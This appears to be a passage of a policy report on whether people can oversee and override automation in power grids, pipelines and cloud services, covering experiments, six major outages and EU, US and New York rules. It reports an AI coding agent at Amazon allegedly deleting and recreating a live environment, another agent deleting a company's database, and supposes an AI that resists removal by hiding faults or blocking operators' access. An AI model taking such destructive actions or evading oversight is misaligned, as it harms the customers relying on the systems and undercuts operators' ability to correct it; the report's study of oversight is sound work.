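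In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy studied adaptive automation, which moves tasks between software and people as conditions change. Participants in a simulated cockpit supervised an automatic engine-monitoring system for three 30-minute sessions and at first detected few of its failures. Some of them did the monitoring by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and afterwards they detected significantly more failures than participants who had never taken over.

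Ten minutes of manual work is a small burden if a person can do the task at all. For example, a utility could ask a dispatcher to plan one routine switching job per shift without the assistant. It could not ask anyone to balance the grid's frequency by hand, so the only realistic options for tasks like that are a simulator or a conventional backup.

Designers can also leave people part of the job permanently. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared many ways of dividing a simulated control task between a person and a computer. Automating the execution of decisions helped most under normal conditions, but people recovered worse from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. The TenneT operators who telephone their own switching orders may therefore be better prepared for a failure than colleagues who only click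 to approve.

Showing people what the automation is doing has had mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that it helped when software controlled individual components. The third experiment did not find the same benefit when software carried out the steps of a procedure. AI agents are more like the second kind of software, so a clear display may help less with an agent than with an automatic valve.

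Lengthening the time to harm can also be effective. In the water tank example, an interlock that kept the pumps above 400 cubic meters an hour would give people 20 hours to respond instead of 10.

Bainbridge warned against making the software fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting occasional errors to test CAISO's reviewers or crane supervisors would carry a smaller risk of the same kind, so a company would have to do it sparingly.

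### Years of routine supervision

Failures are far more common in experiments than at work. If a plant's AI controller fails once a year and five crews share the shifts equally, each crew faces a failure about once in five years, or once in 8,760 hours on duty. A participant who sees one failure in a 30-minute session encounters failures about 17,500 times as often, and usually suspects that something will go wrong. In this respect, experiments probably overestimate how well people would respond at work.

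Experiments may underestimate how well professionals can take back control, because many participants are students who learned the task that morning, work alone and lose nothing if they fail. The US nuclear regulator ran three large experiments with novices on control room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full simulator. Few other fields have done this, so it is often unclear how far results from students apply to professionals.

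Another limit of simulators, which Bainbridge noticed, is that engineers can program only faults they have thought of, while the failures that most need a person may be ones nobody expected. She recommended using simulators to teach general strategies for such cases. An experiment can measure how well people apply those strategies to an unexpected fault that the researchers devised, but a learned controller may fail in a way the researchers have not foreseen.

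Skill loss over a career is the hardest effect to study. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. A 30-minute session can't reproduce that change. Researchers would need to time crews on the same faults every year as AI took over more of their work, and compare them with similar crews elsewhere. No grid, port or telecom company appears to have published such a study. A company would have to start one while it still employed people who had done the job without AI.

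## What past infrastructure failures show about override and dependence

Unlike simulator exercises, real failures show how people respond when they aren't expecting a fault that day and, in many cases, have worked with the same automation for years. Six large failures since 2003 have detailed public records, mostly from official investigations or the companies themselves. The automation in all six was conventional, and the published causes do not include AI. These failures are direct evidence about how people lose and regain control of automated infrastructure, but only indirect evidence about AI. A much smaller disruption at Amazon in December 2025 did involve an AI agent.

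| Failure | Role of automation | What people could still do | Time to recover | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Alarm software failed unnoticed | Relieve the lines, had they known | Up to 2 days, over a week in parts of Ontario | An area with 50 million people |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Attackers took over remote control | Close breakers by hand | 3 to 6 hours | About 225,000 customers |
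| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Staff shut it down as a precaution | Run small sections by hand | 5 days until restart | Nearly 16,000 gas stations |
| Facebook, 2021 | A safety check failed to block a bad command | Travel to the data centers | About 6 hours | Users worldwide |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Generators disconnected themselves | Restart the grid afterwards | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | Nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal |
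| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Address software deleted a vital record | Restore it by hand | 14.5 hours | Users of many online services |

### Learning that something is wrong

The blackout of August 14, 2003 began in Ohio, where a power station belonging to the utility FirstEnergy shut down unexpectedly and three of the company's high-capacity lines short-circuited against trees it had failed to trim, according to EEPower. FirstEnergy's operators relied on a program that displayed and sounded alarms when something happened on their grid, and they didn't know it had stopped working.

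When FirstEnergy then lost another line, Sammis-Star, the power that line had carried overloaded lines in neighboring areas, and the failure spread across eight states and into Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) put the lost demand at 61,800 MW. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

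Until Sammis-Star failed, the operators presumably had the authority and equipment to relieve the overloaded lines, for example by disconnecting some customers. But they saw no reason to. People in laboratory studies often miss faults because their attention drifts, whereas FirstEnergy's operators could have been fully alert and still seen nothing wrong. An observer who counted human interventions in the control room that afternoon might have concluded that the grid was running well.

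Investigators disagreed somewhat about how much to blame the software. The task force found in its interim report that the software's failure "may have contributed significantly", IT World Canada reported. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and attributes the blackout to what people and organizations decided, did or failed to do. These views are compatible, because the program did fail, but a well-run control room would have had some way to notice, such as a separate device that sounds when the program stops sending a regular signal.

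### Getting to the equipment

The failure was obvious to Facebook's engineers in October 2021, but they struggled to reach the machines they needed to fix. Facebook (2021) explained that it had been doing routine maintenance on its backbone, the fiber network that links its data centers. A command meant to measure the backbone's available capacity instead disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had an interlock, a tool that checks commands and blocks dangerous ones, but a bug stopped it from working.

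A second automatic safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's address servers, which supply the internet addresses of its services, are designed to withdraw from the internet if they can't reach the data centers, on the assumption that their own connection is faulty. That rule is sensible when one location has a problem, but the whole backbone was down, so every location withdrew at once. Nobody outside could find Facebook, even though the address servers were still running.

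The engineers' normal remote access depended on the network that had failed, and their backup access was down too. Losing the address servers also broke many of the tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook had to send people to the data centers, where physical security slowed them down. Once inside, they had to work on equipment designed to be hard to modify.

Restoring the network created another risk. Individual data centers had reduced their power use by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The engineers had never practiced losing the backbone, but they were well prepared for the restoration because they had long run drills in which they took a data center or a whole region offline. They brought the services back gradually without another major failure.

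This is one company's account of one event, but the contrast between the two stages is some evidence that drills help. The event also raises the question of whether an override would still work after the failure that makes it necessary. Remote crane operators at Yangshan would face the same problem if their network failed, since they have no cabs to climb into.

Facebook concluded that the extra security was still worth the slower recovery. That may be right for a social network, where an intruder could do more harm than a few hours of downtime. That tradeoff would be harder to justify for a service whose failure quickly causes harm.

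### Repairing automation by hand

At Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, people had to repair a fault that the automation could not fix. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces the October 2025 outage to the software that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

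One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for directing traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect. On the night of October 19, they interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, began to apply it, and was unusually delayed.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
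3. The delayed Enactor caught up and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was by then out of date.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up old plans and deleted the one that was now in use.

This left the database's regional address empty and prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. AWS had built three Enactors for resilience, but the fault arose from an interaction between two of them.

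The database became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and restored the address records 107 minutes later, by 2:25 a.m. Customers could connect again by 2:40 a.m., but the wider disruption continued until 2:20 p.m., so the original fault accounted for only about a fifth of the total time.

Much of the rest came from other automation trying to recover. The software that tracks AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to register them all again, but there were so many that attempts expired before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines at 4:14 a.m. This cleared the problem in just over an hour.

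Later that morning, an automatic health check wrongly marked new servers as faulty because their network settings hadn't arrived yet. It repeatedly removed working equipment from service and put it back. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers successfully overrode the system nearly three hours later, at 9:36 a.m., by turning off the function that was removing capacity.

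AWS then disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It had described this automation as crucial for keeping hundreds of thousands of records up to date, so it evidently had some way to manage without it for a while. The summary doesn't explain how, or how much staff time it took. AWS also planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, could remove after failed health checks.

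Engineers could reconstruct what happened step by step because the Enactors followed written rules. With a learned controller, diagnosis might have taken longer than 50 minutes.

### Running the system by hand

After a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine in 2015, crews restored it without repairing their control software. On December 23, attackers entered the computers of Kyivoblenergo, a regional electricity distributor, and disconnected 30 substations, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Nearly 225,000 customers lost power across all the affected companies, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*.

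The companies sent staff to the substations, where they switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers themselves. All customers had power again within three to six hours, though the control system was still infected and the grid ran with restrictions afterwards. SANS, which trains security specialists, praised the crews but warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way.

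Staffing is one reason for that warning. Suppose a crew needs an hour for each substation, including the drive. Ten crews can then restore 30 substations in three hours, but 300 would take them 30 hours. With the same breakers and the same attack, a utility that had kept only two crews would need 15 hours to restore the original 30.

Colonial Pipeline, which moves about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found it much easier to stop its system than to run it by hand. Just before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer, and a supervisor ordered the whole pipeline shut down. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), Colonial's chief executive told senators that staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 a.m. and had closed all 5,500 miles by 6:10.

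The investigation had found no sign that the attackers reached the software that runs the pipeline. Colonial stopped the fuel because it couldn't rule out that they had, and it didn't begin restarting the pipeline until the evening of May 12. In the meantime, it moved some fuel by operating local lines manually, while employees read pressure gauges along the route.

Senator Hawley asked whether Colonial could run the whole pipeline manually. Blount replied that his team had considered this but decided that repairing the computers would be quicker. He added that many of the people who had once operated such systems by hand "are retiring or they are gone", according to the record of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). Colonial still had some of these people, and they ran the small sections manually. Blount had an interest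 in defending his company, so this admission is more credible than his praise for its response.

The federal pipeline safety regulator sought to fine Colonial nearly $1 million, alleging that the company was not ready for manual operation and restart and that this made the fuel shortage worse. Colonial's lawyer called the suggestion "inappropriate and incorrect", according to E&E News' *Colonial fights charges of ‘ad hoc’ response to pipeline hack*. Neither side disputes that the pipeline was down for days, or that Colonial ran only part of it by hand.

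### When people are too slow

On April 28, 2025, control room staff in Spain and Portugal had almost no chance to intervene once the power grid began to collapse. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, gives the timeline in seconds.

At 12:32:57, Spain lost 355 MW of generation in Granada. It lost another 727 MW in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces one second after that. Excessive voltage caused these disconnections. Many of the generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss raised it further and caused others to disconnect. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the alternating-current lines linking Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

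Both countries had automatic emergency plans that disconnect customers when supply falls short. The plans worked as designed but, like the hospital's thermostat, protected against a different danger. They could not stop this blackout because disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further.

Spanish operators still manually connect and disconnect shunt reactors, devices that lower the voltage. They had disconnected some that morning when the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators could not connect the rest in time. Many wind and solar plants also ran on a fixed setting that did not respond to voltage.

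ENTSO-E's panel found no single cause, and faster reactors might not have been enough. Still, more automation could have given people more control over the outcome. A survey that counted manual operation as a sign of human control would have scored those reactors favorably.

People mattered much more in the recovery. Operators used power stations that can start without outside electricity to create small working grids, then joined them. Spain had eight of these grids by 3:30 p.m., according to Power Peak Digest, although some early attempts failed. Operators fully restored Portugal's transmission grid at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at 4 a.m. Automation had cut off about 31.5 GW of demand in well under two minutes, by Digital Substation's figures, and people needed most of a day to reconnect it.

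### Economic share and actual losses

The Iberian blackout is a useful test of whether a sector's share of the economy predicts the damage from losing it, because almost everyone lost electricity at once. But estimates of Spain's losses vary more than tenfold.

CaixaBank, a Spanish bank, estimated that the blackout in Spain caused a loss of nearly €400 million from card payments, online purchases and cash withdrawals, according to The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million* (2025). The Spanish government gave a preliminary upper limit of €800 million, about half from lower consumer spending and half from lost industrial production (Catalan News, *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m*, 2025). The employers' association CEOE put the loss at €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of GDP. Ghana News Agency's *Business group says power outage in Spain caused €1.6bn in damages* (2025) also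 cites bank analysts who expected losses of between €2.25 billion and €4.5 billion.

If €1.6 billion is 0.1% of GDP, Spain produces about €4.4 billion on an average day, which gives a better sense of scale:

| Estimate | Loss | Share of an average day's output |
|---|---|---|
| CaixaBank | €0.4 billion | 9% |
| Spanish government, upper limit | €0.8 billion | 18% |
| CEOE | €1.6 billion | 37% |
| Bank analysts | €2.25 to €4.5 billion | 51% to 103% |

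The highest figure exceeds the value of everything Spain produces in a day, so it could be right only if the blackout also destroyed a lot of equipment or stopped production for much longer. Some of this happened. Insurance Journal's *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) reports damaged industrial ovens, refineries that might need a week or more to resume full operation, and losses of up to €190 million in the meat industry.

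CaixaBank Research assumed that the blackout affected only household consumption, so its estimate excludes investment and exports and is probably too low as a total. CEOE's president announced his figure the morning after the blackout, before anyone could have had complete data (The Corner, *CEOE estimates impact of Monday’s blackout at €1.6 billion, 0.1% of GDP*).

Daily sales records should be more reliable, though still imperfect. In *The April 28 blackout in daily sales*, Spain's tax agency found a smaller effect than one might expect and unusually high sales the next day, as businesses recovered part of what they had lost. But companies issue some invoices well after the sale, and the agency revised its figures upward a week later. Any estimate also depends on guessing what people would have bought if the power had stayed on.

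The estimates still allow a rough comparison. Retail electricity sales are a little under 2% of GDP in the United States, less than the 4% that Baqaee and Farhi gave for electricity production. Spain's retail share is probably similar. At 2%, the share rule implies that a full day without electricity would cost about €88 million. CaixaBank's partial estimate is more than four times that, and CEOE's is about 18 times, although most customers were without power for less than a day.

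A model in which nothing can replace electricity also does badly, because it predicts that output falls to zero. Spaniards had batteries, generators and cash, and postponed some purchases until Tuesday. The loss therefore depended heavily on how long the outage lasted. If the operators had needed a week to restart the grid, fewer people could have waited.

Colonial's share of the economy was far smaller. Its sales don't appear in the Senate record, but it paid its owners $670 million in 2018, which was more than its net income that year and about 0.003% of US GDP. A dividend is a poor substitute for sales, but even sales of ten times that payout would have been only about 0.03% of GDP.

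The Colonial Pipeline shutdown left nearly 16,000 gas stations without fuel, some of them because of panic buying. The pipeline normally moves 100 million gallons a day, so the stoppage of about five and a half days delayed about 550 million gallons, worth roughly $1.6 billion at $3 a gallon. The loss could be lower, because trucks carried some of the fuel and drivers bought much of the rest later, or higher, because that figure leaves out the cost to people who couldn't get to work.

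The attackers gained leverage from this without controlling any pumps. Blount decided to negotiate on the first day and paid $4.4 million on the second, because he wanted every means of restarting the pipeline. The ransom was worth about as much as the fuel Colonial normally carries in 20 minutes. The US government later recovered most of the bitcoin, but the payment is strong evidence that someone who threatens a chokepoint can get concessions out of proportion to the chokepoint's share of the economy.

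### An AI agent at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that an AI agent, Amazon's coding tool Kiro, had contributed to a disruption at AWS two months earlier. It said engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours.

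Amazon published a reply disputing the story. It said the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning someone had given the wrong access permissions, and that this could happen with any tool or a manual change. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. No customer had contacted Amazon about it.

The two accounts agree that something went wrong in December 2025, that Kiro was involved, and that Amazon afterwards required a second person to review changes to live systems. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources, and Amazon's published reply doesn't address it.

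Several Amazon employees also told the Financial Times that another of the company's AI tools had been at the center of a second, earlier disruption. Amazon told the newspaper that it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two accounts could both be true if the disruption stayed inside the company.

Whether the failure was "user error" or "AI error" matters less for human control than it might seem. If both accounts are broadly right, a person granted too much access, the agent chose a destructive change, and nobody reviewed it. Amazon would normally have had a human in the loop, but a setting removed that protection without anyone deciding that the agent should work alone.

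Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that claim would require knowing how many changes people and agents each make, how risky those changes are, and how many go wrong.

Cost Explorer is also very different from a power grid. The Financial Times described the disruption as much less severe than the October outage, which had forced ChatGPT and other services offline. This disruption and a coding agent's deletion of a company's live database in 2025 are evidence that agents with broad permissions can damage live computer systems. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, or of what agents could do to physical equipment with its own interlocks.

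In a later Financial Times report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon engineers said their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts. If they are right, job cuts could make a company slower to correct its AI agents, even if the agents themselves had not changed.

### Failures that leave no report

AWS publishes summaries of its major outages, and as of July 2026 the most recent summary covered the October 2025 outage. AWS presumably considered the December disruption too small to include. Outsiders know about it only because employees talked to a newspaper.

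Public failure reports can't be used to estimate how often human override works, because they leave out faults that staff corrected before customers noticed. Suppose a company's automation causes 1,000 faults a year, and staff correct 990 of them before customers notice. The other ten lead to public reports, and in all ten people intervened too late. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that override never works, when it worked 99% of the time. The reports also leave out failures that automation prevented, so they can't be used to determine whether a system would be safer under manual control.

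People who report on a failure may also have something to protect. Facebook and AWS described their own mistakes, and Blount was answering questions from senators. The Iberian investigation was more independent. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists a panel of 49 members, including regulators, led by two people from grid companies that the blackout had not affected. But the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators also had seats on the panel.

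Most of these failures were accidents, and nothing was trying to stop the engineers from fixing them. An AI system that resisted removal might deliberately hide the kind of fault that FirstEnergy's software failed to report, or block the kind of access that Facebook's engineers lost by accident.

The attack on Ukraine is the closest of the six to that situation. The attackers had corrupted the control equipment, so the companies could not regain control just by logging in. The crews succeeded because they could reach the breakers by road and close them without the network. An AI system that also assigned the crews' work and controlled the substation doors could make such a recovery much harder.

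## What regulators and public records can see today

Failure reports cover only the days when control broke down, so outsiders need routine records, such as inventories, licenses, logs and test results, to judge how much control people have on an ordinary day. Regulators have only recently begun to collect these for AI, and most older records measure other things.

### New York's inventory

On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how the state's electric, gas and water utilities use AI, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). Companies had 60 days to file their first reports and must then file twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reports that officials consider this one of the first such efforts in the United States.

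The commission's main reason is that it doesn't know how much AI the utilities use. Utility Dive reports that it also worries about made-up outputs, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The uses it already knew about are mostly far removed from operating equipment. They include predicting outages, checking drone images for trees near power lines, and finding room on the grid for large new customers.

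The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition covers a forecasting tool whose output nobody acts on and an agent that opens breakers. Read literally, it may also cover a protective relay, which decides when to open a breaker. One utility could list thousands of relays and another none, so the totals will mean little. The inventory will be informative only if utilities explain in each entry what the system does and who acts on its output.

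Neither news account mentions overrides, how often they happen, or manual fallback. The order does require utilities to disclose their policies, procedures and protocols for AI, which the commission will compare with widely accepted governance frameworks. Some of those documents may name the people who can stop a system, but written procedures are only weak evidence of what staff could do in practice.

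The first reports were due around November 16. By early December, nobody appeared to have publicly described what they contain. Utilities can ask the commission to keep sensitive material confidential, so the public versions may leave out the details that matter most for control.

A petition in Connecticut is more relevant to human control. In October 2026, the state's attorney general and consumer counsel asked its utility regulator to require details of each AI system, including the level of human oversight and the role of outside vendors, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) makes clear that the review concerns the management of electric, gas and water systems, although WSHU in places describes it as covering the regulator's own AI.

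The petition is only a request, and "level of human oversight" is a vague term. A hospital where one clerk approves everything the software proposes could truthfully answer that it has a human in the loop.

Elsewhere, companies mostly choose what to reveal. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, announced in September 2026 that it would use AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", but it declined to tell Utility Dive which processes. Its examples were financial planning and forecasting, so the agents may never control pumps or breakers. Its finance chief also said that people would remain accountable. Outsiders cannot check what the agents control or whether people remain accountable for them.

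### The EU's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act contains a much more specific duty. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or reverse its decisions, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

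The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use these systems to provide competent human oversight, monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months.

A strict reading of "safe state" in Article 14 would require a fallback for some infrastructure. A boiler is usually safe when it is off, but a city's water pumps are not unless something else can run them. The article doesn't state this requirement explicitly, and it doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that a crew can detect, diagnose and correct a fault before it causes harm.

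Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. That is probably a weak protection, given the laboratory evidence that training and instructions don't prevent the bias.

Companies often treat an organizational chart as proof of oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It lists better evidence: a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for stepping in, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Only the record could show that oversight worked, because the other four items show only that a company has planned for it.

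Six months of logs may not contain such an event. If a controller misbehaves at random about once a year, the chance that the last six months include at least one case is

1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

An inspector would therefore usually find no example of people taking back control, whether or not they could do it. The Act requires records to be kept longer where a system's purpose calls for it, which might help, but a drill would still be needed to test whether people can take back control.

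### Which systems the duty covers

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. According to RTR, Austria's telecom regulator, in infrastructure these are AI systems that serve as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Ports are not on the list, but a crane's safety equipment may come under EU machinery law, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add matching AI requirements to that law.

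The Act's explanatory notes use the term "safety component" in a way that could leave out the most important systems. *Recital 55* describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. An AI system that monitors the pressure would qualify, but the learned controller that runs the pumps might not, because the water supply depends on it. In that case, the law would guarantee people a way to override the pressure monitor but not the pump controller.

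The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), excludes AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimization, efficiency or automation where these have nothing to do with safety. But it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Even an AI dispatcher used to cut costs therefore seems to be included, because its failure could cut power to people who depend on electric medical equipment. A data center's cooling controller is harder to classify, because overheating mainly threatens the servers.

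The European Commission's guidance leans towards a narrow reading of the high-risk category. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway", since an infrastructure system must meet several conditions at once to count as high-risk. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an AI system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centers as an example of a high-risk system. The Commission also lists AI that optimizes a network, apparently as an example of a system that is not high-risk. If so, a European operator could run an agent like the one on Australia's broadband network without any duty under Article 14.

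None of this is settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### Dates and registers

The duties for infrastructure were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the regulation adopted in July 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027, so no European utility has to comply with Article 14 yet. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028.

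Many existing systems may never have to comply, because the duties cover systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private utility that installs a learned controller in November 2027 could run it for a decade without being subject to Article 14. The amended text doesn't settle whether retraining the controller on new data counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change, which might bring in some municipal water companies.

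The Act also creates an EU database of high-risk systems. Most of it is open to the public, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, critical infrastructure systems are instead listed in national registers, which governments don't have to publish. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since a list of the AI systems that protect a country's grid would interest an attacker. But AI systems that aren't safety components don't have to appear in the EU database or the national registers, so even an official with access to all of them couldn't use them to count the AI systems that run infrastructure.

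Other governments have similar gaps. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for comparing AI policy in seven countries and the EU. According to the paper, existing policies often don't directly address who has authority over an AI agent, who monitors it and who can intervene, even though an agent may complete several steps before anyone reviews the result. The method grades policies as written, not how well governments enforce them.

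### Guidance and certified operators in North America

The voluntary guidance that CISA and its foreign partners issued in December 2025 comes closer than any of these rules to describing a utility that keeps control of its AI systems, because it covers human approval, fallbacks and manual skills. It also encourages operators to ask vendors how they have built AI into their products, which suggests that some operators could not complete New York's inventory without their vendors' help.

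But operators don't have to report whether they follow it. An outsider can use it as a standard for judging a utility but gets no data from it.

Older grid rules are binding. NERC's standards require the companies that control North America's high-voltage grid to put certified operators in real-time control positions. Operators must pass an exam to become certified and keep up with training, some of it in simulations, to stay certified. Another standard requires these companies to have backup control facilities they can bring into full use within two hours. Once a year, they must time a switch to the backup and run it for at least two hours.

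The annual test is unusual because it requires a company to demonstrate a fallback. But it covers the loss of a control center, and the backup center may use the same software. So a company could pass every year without showing that its staff can manage without an AI assistant.

Certification has a similar weakness. It ensures that a qualified person is in the control room but not that this person makes the decisions. Dispatchers who accepted every plan that software drafted would fully satisfy the rule. The training requirement is still valuable because it maintains a supply of people who have at least practiced the job.

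NERC's standards also generally apply only to equipment at 100 kV and above. The agent in Xinchang switched lines at 10 and 35 kV, so an American equivalent would probably fall outside them. Most of the home batteries and car chargers in a virtual power plant probably would too.

### California's takeover reports

The longest public record of people taking back control from AI covers self-driving cars. Under rules that took effect in 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test these cars to report their mileage and every "disengagement" each year. A disengagement occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because the test driver has to take over immediately for safety. The department released the first reports in January 2016.

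Early reports also included how long drivers took to respond to an alert. Google's drivers averaged 0.84 seconds, less than a third of the average that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found in driving studies. They were trained for the job and were supposed to be watching the road, unlike many participants in those studies. Takeover time depends on the person and the situation, so it can't be treated as a property of the machine.

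The reports became a popular way to rank companies but were badly suited to it, because each company had to judge which takeovers safety had required. Apple reported 69,510 disengagements over 79,745 miles for 2018, or about one every 1.1 miles. From July of that year it counted only those it considered important and recorded 28 over 56,135 miles, or about one every 2,000 miles. Most of the difference presumably came from the change in what Apple counted.

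Takeover rates also depend on where the cars drive. Suppose a car needs a takeover once every 1,000 miles in a city and once every 50,000 miles on a freeway. With the same software, a company that does 90% of its driving on freeways will average about 8,500 miles per takeover, while one that does 90% in the city will average about 1,100.

Some companies also had too few disengagements to support a ranking. In 2019 Baidu reported one disengagement every 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo's one every 13,219. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles, with six disengagements. If these events happen at random, six is consistent with a true average of about 8,300 to 49,000 miles, a range that includes Waymo's figure. Comparisons of infrastructure operators would have the same problem, since a well-run plant might have only a few serious overrides a year.

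Publishing the count may have made testing less safe, because a company that wanted a better figure could tell its drivers to wait a little longer before taking the wheel. Kyle Vogt, a founder of the self-driving car company Cruise, criticized the measure in a 2020 essay, "The Disengagement Myth", mainly because companies count different things. He had a commercial interest in how the public judged his cars, but he seems correct on this point.

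California's public record of disengagements, when a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, has become less complete as cars have begun to carry paying passengers without a driver. Companies must report disengagements during testing, but not during a commercial service that the state has approved. The state began to allow tests without a driver in 2018, and later reports identify whether the software, a driver, a remote operator or a passenger ended autonomous mode. They no longer include response times.

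In April 2025 the department proposed to replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect driving, and to collect data on other events, such as vehicles that get stuck in the road. The new reports would depend less on a test driver's judgment and would probably be a better record of safety. But they would be a worse record of human control, because they would count system failures rather than how people responded to them.

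### Ben Green's objection

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms and argues that such rules can do harm. Some of the policies restrict decisions made entirely by software, others require that people be free to depart from its advice, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement.

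Green's first criticism is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The research he reviews suggests that they struggle to judge an algorithm's advice, often overriding it when it is right and accepting it when it is wrong. His second criticism, which follows from the first, is that requiring human oversight makes an unreliable system look safe, so an agency may adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. When the system fails, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to be supervising it.

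The argument applies to infrastructure. A regulator could approve an AI dispatcher because it has a stop button and a certified operator, even if the operator would need an hour to understand a fault that causes a blackout in ten minutes. The regulator might have examined the system more closely if it had no stop button.

The natural response is to make the duty depend on tested performance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something similar by requiring licensed reactor operators to pass an operating test every year, normally with simulator exercises. An operator who fails needs more training before returning to licensed work. A regulator could likewise let a utility count human supervision as a safeguard only after its crews had caught planted faults in time.

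Green would probably accept much of this. He proposes that agencies justify the use of an algorithm in advance, produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit both to public review. Much of his evidence concerns decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where the right answer may never become clear. It is much easier to measure whether a crew restored water pressure in time, so the reply seems stronger for pumps and power lines than for courts.

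Tests can't fully answer the objection, because they have the same limits as simulator experiments, and they help only if the regulator acts on the results. If no crew can pass, as would surely happen with a grid's frequency control, the regulator should require an interlock and stop describing the operator as a safeguard.

### What no public record contains

None of these records covers all three parts of the question of who runs a system.

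| Record | Who decides | Who can override | Who could run it without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's reports | Perhaps, if entries describe each system's role | Perhaps, in written procedures | No known requirement |
| EU duties, from December 2027 | National registers list safety components only | The design must allow it, but no timed test is required | Only implied, by the "safe state" |
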